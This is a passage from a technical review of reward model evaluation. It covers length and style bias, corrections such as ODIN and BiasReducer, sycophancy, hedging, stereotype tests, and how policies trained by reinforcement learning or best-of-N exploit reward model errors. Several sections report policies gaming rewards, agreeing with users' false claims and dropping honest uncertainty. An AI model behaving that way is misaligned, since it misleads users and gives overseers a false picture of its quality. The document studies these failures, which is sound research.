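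RM-Bench is public, so the suspicion that V2 was fitted to public benchmarks applies here too. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check with Arena-StyleConflict, a newer set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters picked the plainer answer. The V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 60.0% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right but agreed with only 22.9% of these votes. Some of the disagreement may come from careless votes, which would be unusually common in this set if visitors usually prefer the more elaborate answer. Even so, 22.9% is low enough to doubt that resistance to style on RM-Bench carries over to Arena conversations.

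### Changing the training data

Developers can add adversarial pairs to the training data, in which the worse response has the surface features usually found in the preferred one. If the longer response is preferred in 66 of every 100 pairs, adding 32 pairs in which the shorter one is preferred makes the split even, and the score lead attributable to length alone falls to log(1) = 0.

*OffsetBias* (2024) tested data of this kind on a judge built from Llama 3 8B. Adding the OffsetBias pairs to ordinary preference data raised the judge's accuracy on a set of trick questions from 66.3% to 85.0%. On the 34 questions about length, ordinary preference data accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy from the untrained judge's 23.5% to 76.5%. Adding the OffsetBias pairs raised it to 85.3%, a gain of only three correct answers.

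In Skywork's tests, a reward model trained with OffsetBias data scores 56.9 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, better than either 2024 Skywork model. About a tenth of Skywork's 2024 training pairs also came from OffsetBias, yet its 27B model scored below chance. A modest share of adversarial pairs evidently doesn't outweigh the cues in the rest of the data.

Chen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to fix the reward model's training data, including balancing lengths across the whole dataset, either made the model less accurate or left its scores substantially correlated with length.

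### A separate head for length

ODIN, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, gives the reward model two heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). Training fits their sum to the preference pairs, so the length head can account for choices that people made because of length:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(Q(A) + L(A) − Q(B) − L(B))

Extra terms in the loss push the heads apart:

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

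The first term penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length, and the second rewards a correlation between the length score and length. The third pushes the weights of the two heads, w_Q and w_L, to be perpendicular so that the heads use different features. After training, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on Q alone.

ODIN cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But it was still right on 45.4% of the pairs in which people chose the shorter response, compared with 82.4% of the other pairs. This means it scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from about 78% for the ordinary reward model. People chose the longer response in 66%. ODIN calculates its correlations over batches that mix many prompts, so they can reach zero even if the model still tends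 to give the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

ODIN did improve the policies. Chen and colleagues trained a 7B chat model with many settings and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average response length, because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers. At equal length, policies trained with ODIN did better when responses averaged at least 210 tokens. Subtracting a fixed penalty for length during reinforcement learning helped too, but less. Eight college students also compared responses from policies with similar average response lengths, using only 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

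Scoring each quality separately doesn't always isolate it. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong answers in maths and code overlapped heavily.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so other methods adjust the scores of an existing reward model. The simplest subtracts a length penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. Another uses locally weighted regression to estimate how the score varies with length, then subtracts the whole trend as bias, including any part that reflects better content.

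Shinoda and colleagues propose editing the network's internal activations while it scores a response. They work in three steps:

1. They measure five features of 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt's wording.
2. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with it. These make up less than 2% of the network.
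3. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values.

With those neurons fixed at values m*, the model compares responses A and B by r(A, m*) − r(B, m*), so differences in the neurons no longer affect the result. Shinoda and colleagues tested the three corrections on FsfairX and a small GRM model, but not on any Skywork model. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy.

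| Model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM 2B | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM 2B | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM 2B | Neuron edit | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | Neuron edit | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

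Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids a trade-off between easy and hard comparisons, but judging by the table, this may be because the edit changes very little. Length regression had by far the largest effect. It brought the GRM model close to equal accuracy at all three levels, but it made FsfairX favour plain answers about half as strongly as it had favoured elaborate ones.

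BiasReducer edits only the reward head. For each of several attributes, such as length, formatting or confidence, it estimates a direction C in the network's final list of numbers that varies with the attribute. It then removes part of the head's weight along that direction:

new weights = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, C no longer affects the head's output. For each attribute, Liu, Miao and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy too much on held-out pairs from Skywork's 2024 training data. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the attributes that most affect the scores on that dataset, without needing labels for which responses people preferred. The table shows accuracy before and after applying several edits together.

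| Test | V2 Qwen3 1.7B | Average of five reward models |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 60.0 → 66.9 | 52.5 → 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 22.9 → 39.7 | 32.8 → 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 73.9 → 75.6 | 67.0 → 73.9 |

The first two tests consist of comparisons in which a bias towards style would favour the worse answer. A correction that went too far would also do well on them, as length regression did on the hard comparisons. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this, but the results would be more convincing if they were shown with results on the easy comparisons.

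The edits also helped in training. A 4B policy wrote 274 words per response before reinforcement learning, 331 after training with the unedited 7B reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses 4.29 out of 10 when the policy was trained with the unedited model and 4.53 when it was trained with the edited one. For a second policy, based on Llama 3.2 3B, editing the reward model shortened responses from 318 to 291 words and left the quality rating practically unchanged.

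### When removing one bias strengthens another

A policy that can't raise its score by writing more may find other ways to raise it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with the V2 8B Skywork model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on

Skywork score − λ × tokens / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens must raise the score by 8 points to be worth writing.

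| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made responses 17% shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and answered trivia questions less accurately. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

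Lamparth and colleagues attribute the higher confidence and lower accuracy under a length penalty to the loss of hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop them. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which could also come from having less room to work out an answer.

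Length is also connected to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who other users said had behaved badly. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. However, the training experiment found no significant change in how often the policy gave in to users.

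Standard benchmarks can't detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction will work, even if the researcher knows the true reward. Their proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, and differ only in the starting policy. The correction succeeds in the first case, helps overall but strengthens another bias in the second, strengthens another bias with no overall benefit in the third, and overshoots and makes the policy worse in the fourth. The outcomes differ because training reweights what the starting policy already writes, so the flaws it amplifies depend on that policy.

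To find out what a bias correction did, researchers have to measure how the policy changed, both in true reward and in features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

They also retested length regression on five reward models. It reduced the correlation between score and length, pooled over AlpacaEval prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school arithmetic, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. When they used best-of-N to pick arithmetic answers, the correction lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

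Correcting for length can also make scores less accurate when people prefer the longer answer. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, the length penalty lowered both reward models' accuracy by nearly two points on RewardBench pairs in which the preferred response was longer. A short answer to a request for a full recipe or a complete proof may leave out what the user asked for.

### What an experimenter should report

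A study that uses a reward model as its oracle should report the average response length and amount of formatting for every policy it compares, including the starting policy. These figures are easy to collect. If the winning policy's responses are neither longer nor more heavily formatted than the others', a preference for elaborate answers is unlikely to explain its lead.

If the lengths differ, the study should add a length-matched win rate. Researchers can compare checkpoints with similar average lengths, as Chen and colleagues did, or count only the prompts on which the two responses are about equally long. They should also keep the ordinary win rate, because matching removes any improvement that comes from useful extra detail. The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the GRM model, a length penalty raised the policy's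 length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

Researchers should also measure how the oracle's scores vary with length on their own prompts and responses. Even the direction isn't safe to assume, since the shorter response won 55.6% of pairs in one 2026 oracle experiment. They can start by counting how often the longer of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. That count doesn't separate bias from justified preference, so they should also rewrite a sample of responses to be longer or shorter with the same content, and score both versions.

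If 100 tokens of padding raise the oracle's score by 0.4 points on average, and policy A writes 60 more tokens per response than policy B, length alone would account for about 0.24 points of A's lead. That is about a quarter of a 1-point lead, but 80% of a 0.3-point lead.

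## What other biases do the scores have?

Reward model scores also depend on whether a response agrees with the user, how confident it sounds and which social groups it mentions. The size of these effects varies widely between models, and newer models are less biased in some ways but more biased in others.

### Agreement with the user

A response is sycophantic if it endorses a false claim because the user believes it. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion, because deferring to the user can be reasonable when the model can't identify the right answer. They then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each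 reward model favoured the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | When the suggestion was wrong | When the suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B (Llama 3.1) | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| AllenAI 8B (Llama 3.1) | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

The Skywork models favour a user's wrong answer much less often than the old DeBERTa model does, but the newer AllenAI model does so only slightly less often. The rate also varies by subject. V2 8B favoured the wrong answer on 51% of arithmetic questions but on only 12% of those in PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set.

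In the last column, V2 8B failed to favour the right answer 11% of the time when the user suggested it, even though it had ranked that answer first on all of these questions. Simply adding a sentence to the prompt can change the ranking, so some of the 30.8% may reflect this instability rather than a preference for agreement.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward agreeing with users by deleting the direction in the network's final list of numbers that best separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, this cut V2 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%. But it also cut agreement with correct suggestions, from 35.9% to 16.0%, on questions that the model got wrong by itself.

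In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied fuller responses. They used questions in which the user states a mistaken belief or challenges an earlier answer. A language model wrote 128 responses to each question, 64 with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored the responses with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, none from Skywork.

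The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles. They didn't control for tone or length, so some of the gap could come from an encouraging tone.

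### How selection enlarges a small gap

The effect of best-of-N on sycophancy depends on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring responses. Since best-of-N makes a response that outscores a share u of the others about N × u^(N−1) times as likely, the share of agreeing responses changes by

N × cov(agreement, u^(N−1))

where agreement is 1 for a response that endorses the user's mistake and 0 for one that doesn't.

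Suppose 30% of a policy's responses to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and the rest correct it, and the agreeing responses score half a standard deviation higher on average. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a random agreeing response outscores a random correcting one only 64% of the time. But best-of-16 sampling raises the share of agreeing responses from 30% to about 50%, and best-of-1,000 raises it to about 68%.

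Reinforcement learning can enlarge the gap further. If agreement simply adds a fixed number of points to the score, the policy that best trades score against KL divergence has its odds of agreeing multiplied by

e^(gap / β)

With a gap of 0.3 points and β at 0.1, the odds of agreement at the optimum are about twenty times higher, so the policy's agreement rate rises from 30% to about 90%. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

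The difference in average score between agreeing and correcting responses reliably predicts which kind optimization will favour only when optimization is weak. If a few correcting responses have exceptionally high scores, strong optimization can favour correcting responses even though agreeing ones score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by dividing the prompts according to whether agreeing responses scored higher on average than the others. They then applied best-of-N to a policy that had not written any of those responses. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

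They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false claim, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the reinforcement learning example, the penalty would be 0.3 points, the same as the gap. They prove that this produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among those that don't increase sycophancy. They haven't trained a policy this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

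### Hedged answers

A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it expresses uncertainty. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". V2 8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Hedging also lowered the scores of correct answers. V2 8B scored a plain correct answer above a plain wrong one about 73% of the time, but only about 46% of the time when the correct answer alone was hedged. The drop was 23 percentage points for V2 Qwen3 8B and 31 for the 0.6B model. It was only 9 for DeBERTa, but that model's accuracy on these questions was already near chance.

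Deleting a single direction worked much better here than it did for agreement. It reduced V2 8B's loss of accuracy from 27 points to less than one and changed its RewardBench 2 accuracy by 0.1 points. The corrected model still usually scored the plain version of a correct answer higher when it could identify that answer as correct. When it couldn't, it usually scored the hedged version higher on three of the four datasets and was evenly split on the fourth.

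A related correction had less consistent results. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model gave higher scores to higher confidence on questions it could answer. The correlation was 0.18 for V2 Qwen3 8B, and the correction raised it to 0.39. For V2 8B, the correlation was already 0.35. A correction of the same strength lowered it to 0.13, and a weaker correction left it unchanged. A developer would have to tune this correction separately for each reward model.

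### Option order and familiar styles

The order of options within a prompt can affect a scalar reward model's scores. The model scores each response separately, so it can't favour whichever response it sees first, as an LLM judge comparing two responses may.

Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in a sentence and varied the position of the correct one. V2 8B's accuracy on arithmetic differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, compared with 3 points or less on the other three datasets. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last. Deleting the relevant direction reduced V2 8B's arithmetic gap only to 19 points, and made no difference when the options had letters. This bias matters for experiments with multiple-choice prompts, but probably not for open-ended ones.

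They also tested whether scores depend on how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. For 4,800 responses, they measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text, relative to the other nine. V2 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B and −0.21 with resemblance to Llama 2 7B. Across the ten models, the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in score ranks. Even these weak correlations may not be bias, because Qwen2.5 is newer than Llama 2 and may write better answers.

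### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models, including version 0.2 of the 8B Skywork model and both versions of the 27B. To avoid choosing test responses, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

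The wording of the question affected both which answers scored well and which ones the models distinguished most sharply. When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the models. Some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions.

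Annotators are usually asked which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad responses, which could weaken safety training. They didn't train reward models on both kinds of question to test this explanation.

Christian and colleagues' most worrying results concern words for groups of people. Two of the GRM reward models put "blacks" and "homosexuals" among their lowest-scoring answers, one alongside words for violent crimes and the other alongside fragments of computer code. To see whether people would rank such terms equally low, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" came about 200th in the visitors' ranking but averaged 6,591st across the ten reward models.

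The website's visitors don't represent the general population, and its question differs slightly from the one the reward models received. The oddness of naming a group of people as the greatest thing ever might by itself justify a low score, but it doesn't easily explain a gap of more than 6,000 places. Christian and colleagues think the cause may be safety data in which such terms appear mostly in rejected responses. The average covers all ten models, so the gap for each Skywork model may be quite different.

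### Stereotypes

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests reward models with complete sentences. Its main test, StereoSet, gives a short context and several continuations. For example, after a sentence introducing a Hispanic professor, one continuation says he came to the country illegally, another says he is a legal citizen, and a third is an unrelated sentence about a bruised knee. A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone at work.

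The study examined five reward models closely, including version 0.2 of the 8B Skywork model but no Skywork V2 models. The table shows the models' log-odds converted to percentages. An unbiased model would score about 50 in the first and last columns, while a high figure in the middle column shows that a model's scores respond to context.

| Reward model | Stereotype over anti-stereotype | Stereotype over unrelated sentence | Female over male pronoun |
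|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 51 | 87 | 27 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 54 | 87 | 51 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 53 | 91 | 47 |
| InternLM2 7B | 41 | 44 | 60 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 55 | 95 | 65 |

Skywork's overall figure of 51% is close to neutral because opposite biases offset each other. The model chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of pairs about professions, but in 43% of pairs about race and 40% of pairs about religion. The religion figure comes from only 78 pairs and is statistically compatible with no bias.

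The same pattern appears in a larger group of 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The seven that favoured the anti-stereotype had the highest RewardBench scores among the models that had one, so better models have improved on race but not on gender.

A single test can't establish that a reward model is free of gender bias, because different tests can give conflicting results. ArmoRM treated male and female pronouns almost equally on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four models did.

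The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In the original WinoGender setup, the prompt was only the first part of a sentence. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete it, Skywork chose the male pronoun 61% of the time, down from 73%. InternLM2's unusual preference for unrelated sentences disappeared when the prompt asked for a continuation. On one set of moral questions, all five models seemed no better than chance, with accuracies of 42% to 59%, until a better prompt raised their accuracies to between 69% and 79%.

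The 8B Skywork model preferred the safe response in 92% of safety comparisons, the highest accuracy of the five models, but in only 86% of those about discrimination. It chose the socially acceptable action in 91% of short moral stories. The much larger 27B Skywork model did so in only 65%, despite its higher RewardBench score.

A reward model trained with OffsetBias data was balanced on WinoGender and avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than any other high-ranking model. But it scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. Using such a model to select responses could favor answers that ignore the question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test this, or check whether a clearer prompt would fix the problem as it did for InternLM2. Their datasets are all in English and don't measure whether reward models penalize dialects.

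### Where a bias comes from

A reward model's bias can come from the annotators' choices, from a model that labels the training data, or from the pretrained base model, which may already associate certain words or groups with bad text. The source matters because replacing the annotators won't remove a bias that the base model learned from the web.

Annotator bias should be visible in the human labels. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted perfectly to labels that exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model will favour agreement on average only if the labels do. They chose reward models trained on human comparisons, so the bias toward agreement they measured probably didn't come from an AI labeller, though the base models may have contributed.

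They also suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person is likely to share the mistake. Chatbot Arena collects its votes this way. Researchers could test this by asking both the prompt's author and a stranger to judge the same responses.

Researchers can check whether a reward model copied a bias from the model that labelled its training data by running the same test on both. ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's 2024 training pairs, and both models favour gender stereotypes on StereoSet. This is consistent with copying, but most other reward models have the same bias. On WinoGender, Skywork 8B strongly favours male pronouns and ArmoRM doesn't, which suggests that Skywork didn't copy that bias from ArmoRM.

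The training pairs alone don't explain the pronoun bias either. INF-ORM's developers trained it on a version of Skywork's 2024 pairs with added ratings of how much better each chosen response was. Like Skywork, it started from a Llama 3.1 model, but it chose the male pronoun only 53% of the time, compared with Skywork's 73%. The two models differ in size and training method, and either difference could be responsible. Ghazaryan and Dönmez think gender preference depends largely on the individual training run.

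The base model's influence is easiest to isolate by comparing reward models that share preference data and differ only in their base, and Skywork's two ordinary 8B V2 models come close to this. The Llama 3.1 version favoured wrong suggestions somewhat more often than the Qwen3 version (31% against 24%), and its accuracy fell slightly more when correct answers were hedged (27 points against 23). The two differed most in the effect of option order on arithmetic questions (24 points against 7.5). The base model therefore seems to affect the size of these biases, but both versions have all three.

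Other evidence for inheritance is weaker. Christian and colleagues found that many reward models score common words higher even after accounting for how positive the words are, a bias that could be left over from pretraining. They found that reward models with the same base model ranked words more alike, but most of this similarity disappeared once they accounted for RewardBench rank. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes varied mainly between families of base models, but those families also differ in age and in the preference data developers used with them.

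Researchers could test the source of a bias directly by training reward models from several base models on the same pairs of responses, once with human labels and once with labels from a model, and repeating each combination with different random seeds. If a bias appeared only with the model's labels, the labelling model would be the likely cause. If it changed with the base model but not with the labels, the reward model would more likely have inherited it from the base. Differences between seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

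## Do the scores stay reliable when a model is trained to raise them?

The scores can become much less reliable, because training changes the responses that the reward model scores. A benchmark measures accuracy on responses collected in advance. Training moves the policy away from such responses and towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

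A reward model's mistake can be too rare to noticeably lower its test accuracy but still strongly affect which responses optimization favors. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's responses contains a phrase that earns the highest possible score, regardless of the response's quality. A test set of 2,000 random pairs would contain about four such responses, so the mistake would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But in best-of-1,000 sampling, at least one response would contain the phrase on 63% of prompts, and a response with the phrase would be picked each time. Reinforcement learning could make the phrase even more common. If it adds only one point to the score and β is 0.1, the policy that best trades score against KL divergence uses the phrase in about 96% of its responses.

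### Training on the oracle's scores or on its labels

Some researchers train the policy directly on the oracle's score. A higher score then doesn't show that the policy improved, because the score can also rise when the policy exploits the oracle's errors. Researchers need a different measure to distinguish improvement from exploitation.

In experiments that follow the design of Gao and colleagues, the policy instead trains against a proxy that learned from the oracle's labels. The oracle's score is then a real check on the proxy, but an incomplete one. We can split the proxy's score into three parts:

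proxy score = quality + errors copied from the oracle + the proxy's own errors

Suppose that training raises the proxy's score by 1 point, of which 0.4 points come from better quality, 0.3 from errors the proxy copied from the oracle, and 0.3 from the proxy's own errors. The oracle's score rises by 0.7 points. A researcher who treats the oracle as the truth will conclude that 30% of the proxy's gain was spurious, when the true figure is 60%.

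For example, a proxy trained on V2 8B's labels will probably copy its bias against hedged answers. If the policy then stops expressing uncertainty, both the proxy's and V2 8B's scores rise, and the change looks like an improvement. Training a policy on the oracle's labels with DPO, as in the PILAF experiment, has the same problem.

### Does accuracy predict how training turns out?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the oracle and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much the oracle's score rose, as a share of the rise from optimizing against the oracle itself.

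The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the more accurate proxy always led to the better policy. Proxies with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Checking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.68.

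The quality of the responses in the test pairs also mattered. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the better response in a pair was of middling quality and the worse one was poor. For reinforcement learning, it was most informative when the better response was among the best and the worse one was middling. This makes sense because reinforcement learning changed the policy more, so its later responses were mostly good by the oracle's standard, and the proxy had to distinguish good from very good.

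If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome. Wen and colleagues assumed normally distributed quality and noise and calculated the relationship numerically. Under the same assumptions, it also has a simple formula:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d) / π

where d is the real quality that each extra point of score brings. An accuracy of 85% gives d = 0.79, 77% gives 0.56 and 62% gives only 0.14. But noise alone never makes a policy worse, and only some combinations in the experiments followed this pattern. When the model trained on unflipped labels was the oracle, its score hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. When the oracle was a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, its score eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies with accuracies similar to those in the first case.

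Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found accuracy to be a worse predictor in a more varied test, reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 existing reward models, three times per combination, and used ArmoRM as the oracle. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in the oracle's score was below 0.4 for all four language models, and negative for some. The reward models in the 2024 experiment differed mainly in how many of their labels were wrong, whereas these 13 came from different developers and probably made different kinds of mistakes.

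Shang and colleagues also explain why some mistakes do no damage and others even help. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, training raises or lowers the logit (the log-probability before normalization) of each response at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17.5 times as fast. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first and may stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would be less accurate, but it would train a better policy sooner because the policy would not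 concentrate on that response.

Other mistakes have almost no effect, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes, or a wrong score that is still below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings if every worse response in the comparison scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. A single accuracy figure can't be right for every policy, because the effect of a mistake depends on what the policy already writes.

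### The V2 training runs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also tests the V2 models in training. Two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were given supervised training on example answers and then reinforcement learning with four different Skywork reward models. The table uses the paper's figures to compare each reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks with the scores of the policies trained with it. The policies' scores are averages over two versions of ArenaHard, MT-Bench and WildBench, which test open-ended requests.

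| Training | Reward model's accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with 8B, version 0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with 27B, version 0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| RL with V2 Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with V2 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Here, ranking the four reward models by accuracy gave the right order for both policies. But accuracy couldn't have predicted the second row, where the same reward model lowered one policy's score by 1.6 points and raised the other's by 5.9. The PILAF experiment used that reward model in place of human annotators, with a Llama 3.1 8B policy.

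These runs used the Skywork models' scores for training and other measures for grading, so the improvement with V2 isn't just a higher Skywork score. But LLM judges, not people, grade all four benchmarks. The standard judges are mostly OpenAI models, and OpenAI models also helped to label V2's training pairs, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that the reward model and the judges share. The developers also took the prompts for these runs from their own pool of preference data. If V2 had learned from pairs with the same prompts, it had an advantage over the 2024 models that it wouldn't have on new prompts.

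### From the oracle's win rate to people's

How an oracle's errors affect a comparison between two policies depends on which policy they favour. As a hypothetical example, suppose an oracle prefers a new policy's response to the old policy's on 70 of 100 prompts, and agrees with people about 62% of the time, as the 2024 8B Skywork model does on Chatbot Arena votes.

If the oracle is equally accurate whichever policy it favours, people agree with it on 62% of the 70 prompts where it picked the new policy, or 43.4. They also prefer the new policy on 38% of the other 30, or 11.4. That makes about 55 of the 100 prompts, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the oracle's 70 suggests.

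Now suppose that people agree with the oracle on 55% of the prompts where it favours the new policy and 80% of those where it favours the old one. Overall agreement is almost the same:

0.70 × 55% + 0.30 × 80% = 62.5%

But people now prefer the new policy on only 38.5 + 6 = 44.5 of the 100 prompts, so the oracle's scores show a clear win for a policy that most people would like less.

Overall agreement alone is weak evidence of which of these situations applies. If an oracle disagrees with people on 38 of 100 prompts and scores the new policy higher on 70, people could prefer the new policy on anywhere from 32 to 92. People are guaranteed to prefer the new policy on most prompts only if its win rate under the oracle exceeds 150% minus the rate of agreement. That threshold is 88% for an agreement of 62%, and 73% for the 77% agreement of V2 8B.

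The second situation is a realistic danger because training selects for responses that the oracle, or a proxy that imitates it, scores too highly. The new policy produces more such responses than the old one, so the oracle's errors tend to favour it. The danger is smaller when both policies were optimized to the same extent with the same labels, although one method may still exploit the oracle's errors more than the other.

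### An experiment with two Skywork oracles

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use so far of Skywork V2 models as oracles. In economics, a firm seeks rent when it tries to profit from favourable regulation instead of producing something of value. The paper treats the policy as the firm and the proxy as its regulator. Rent is the part of the proxy's score that the oracle's score doesn't match.

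Their experiment had four steps:

1. They gave small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models supervised training. These models wrote responses to 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests.
2. They labelled about 111,500 pairs of these responses with the oracle, whose score was the average of the V2 8B and V2 Qwen3 8B scores after putting both on the same scale.
3. They trained proxies on the labels. A proxy built on Qwen3 learned faster than one built on Llama 3.2, so they gave it only 3,000 pairs. The two proxies used for reinforcement learning then had the same accuracy, 79.8%.
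4. They trained the Qwen and Llama policies against each proxy for 600 steps, three times per combination.

They also asked the policies ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. An honest response to any of those 300 is that the policy can't verify the thing it was asked about.

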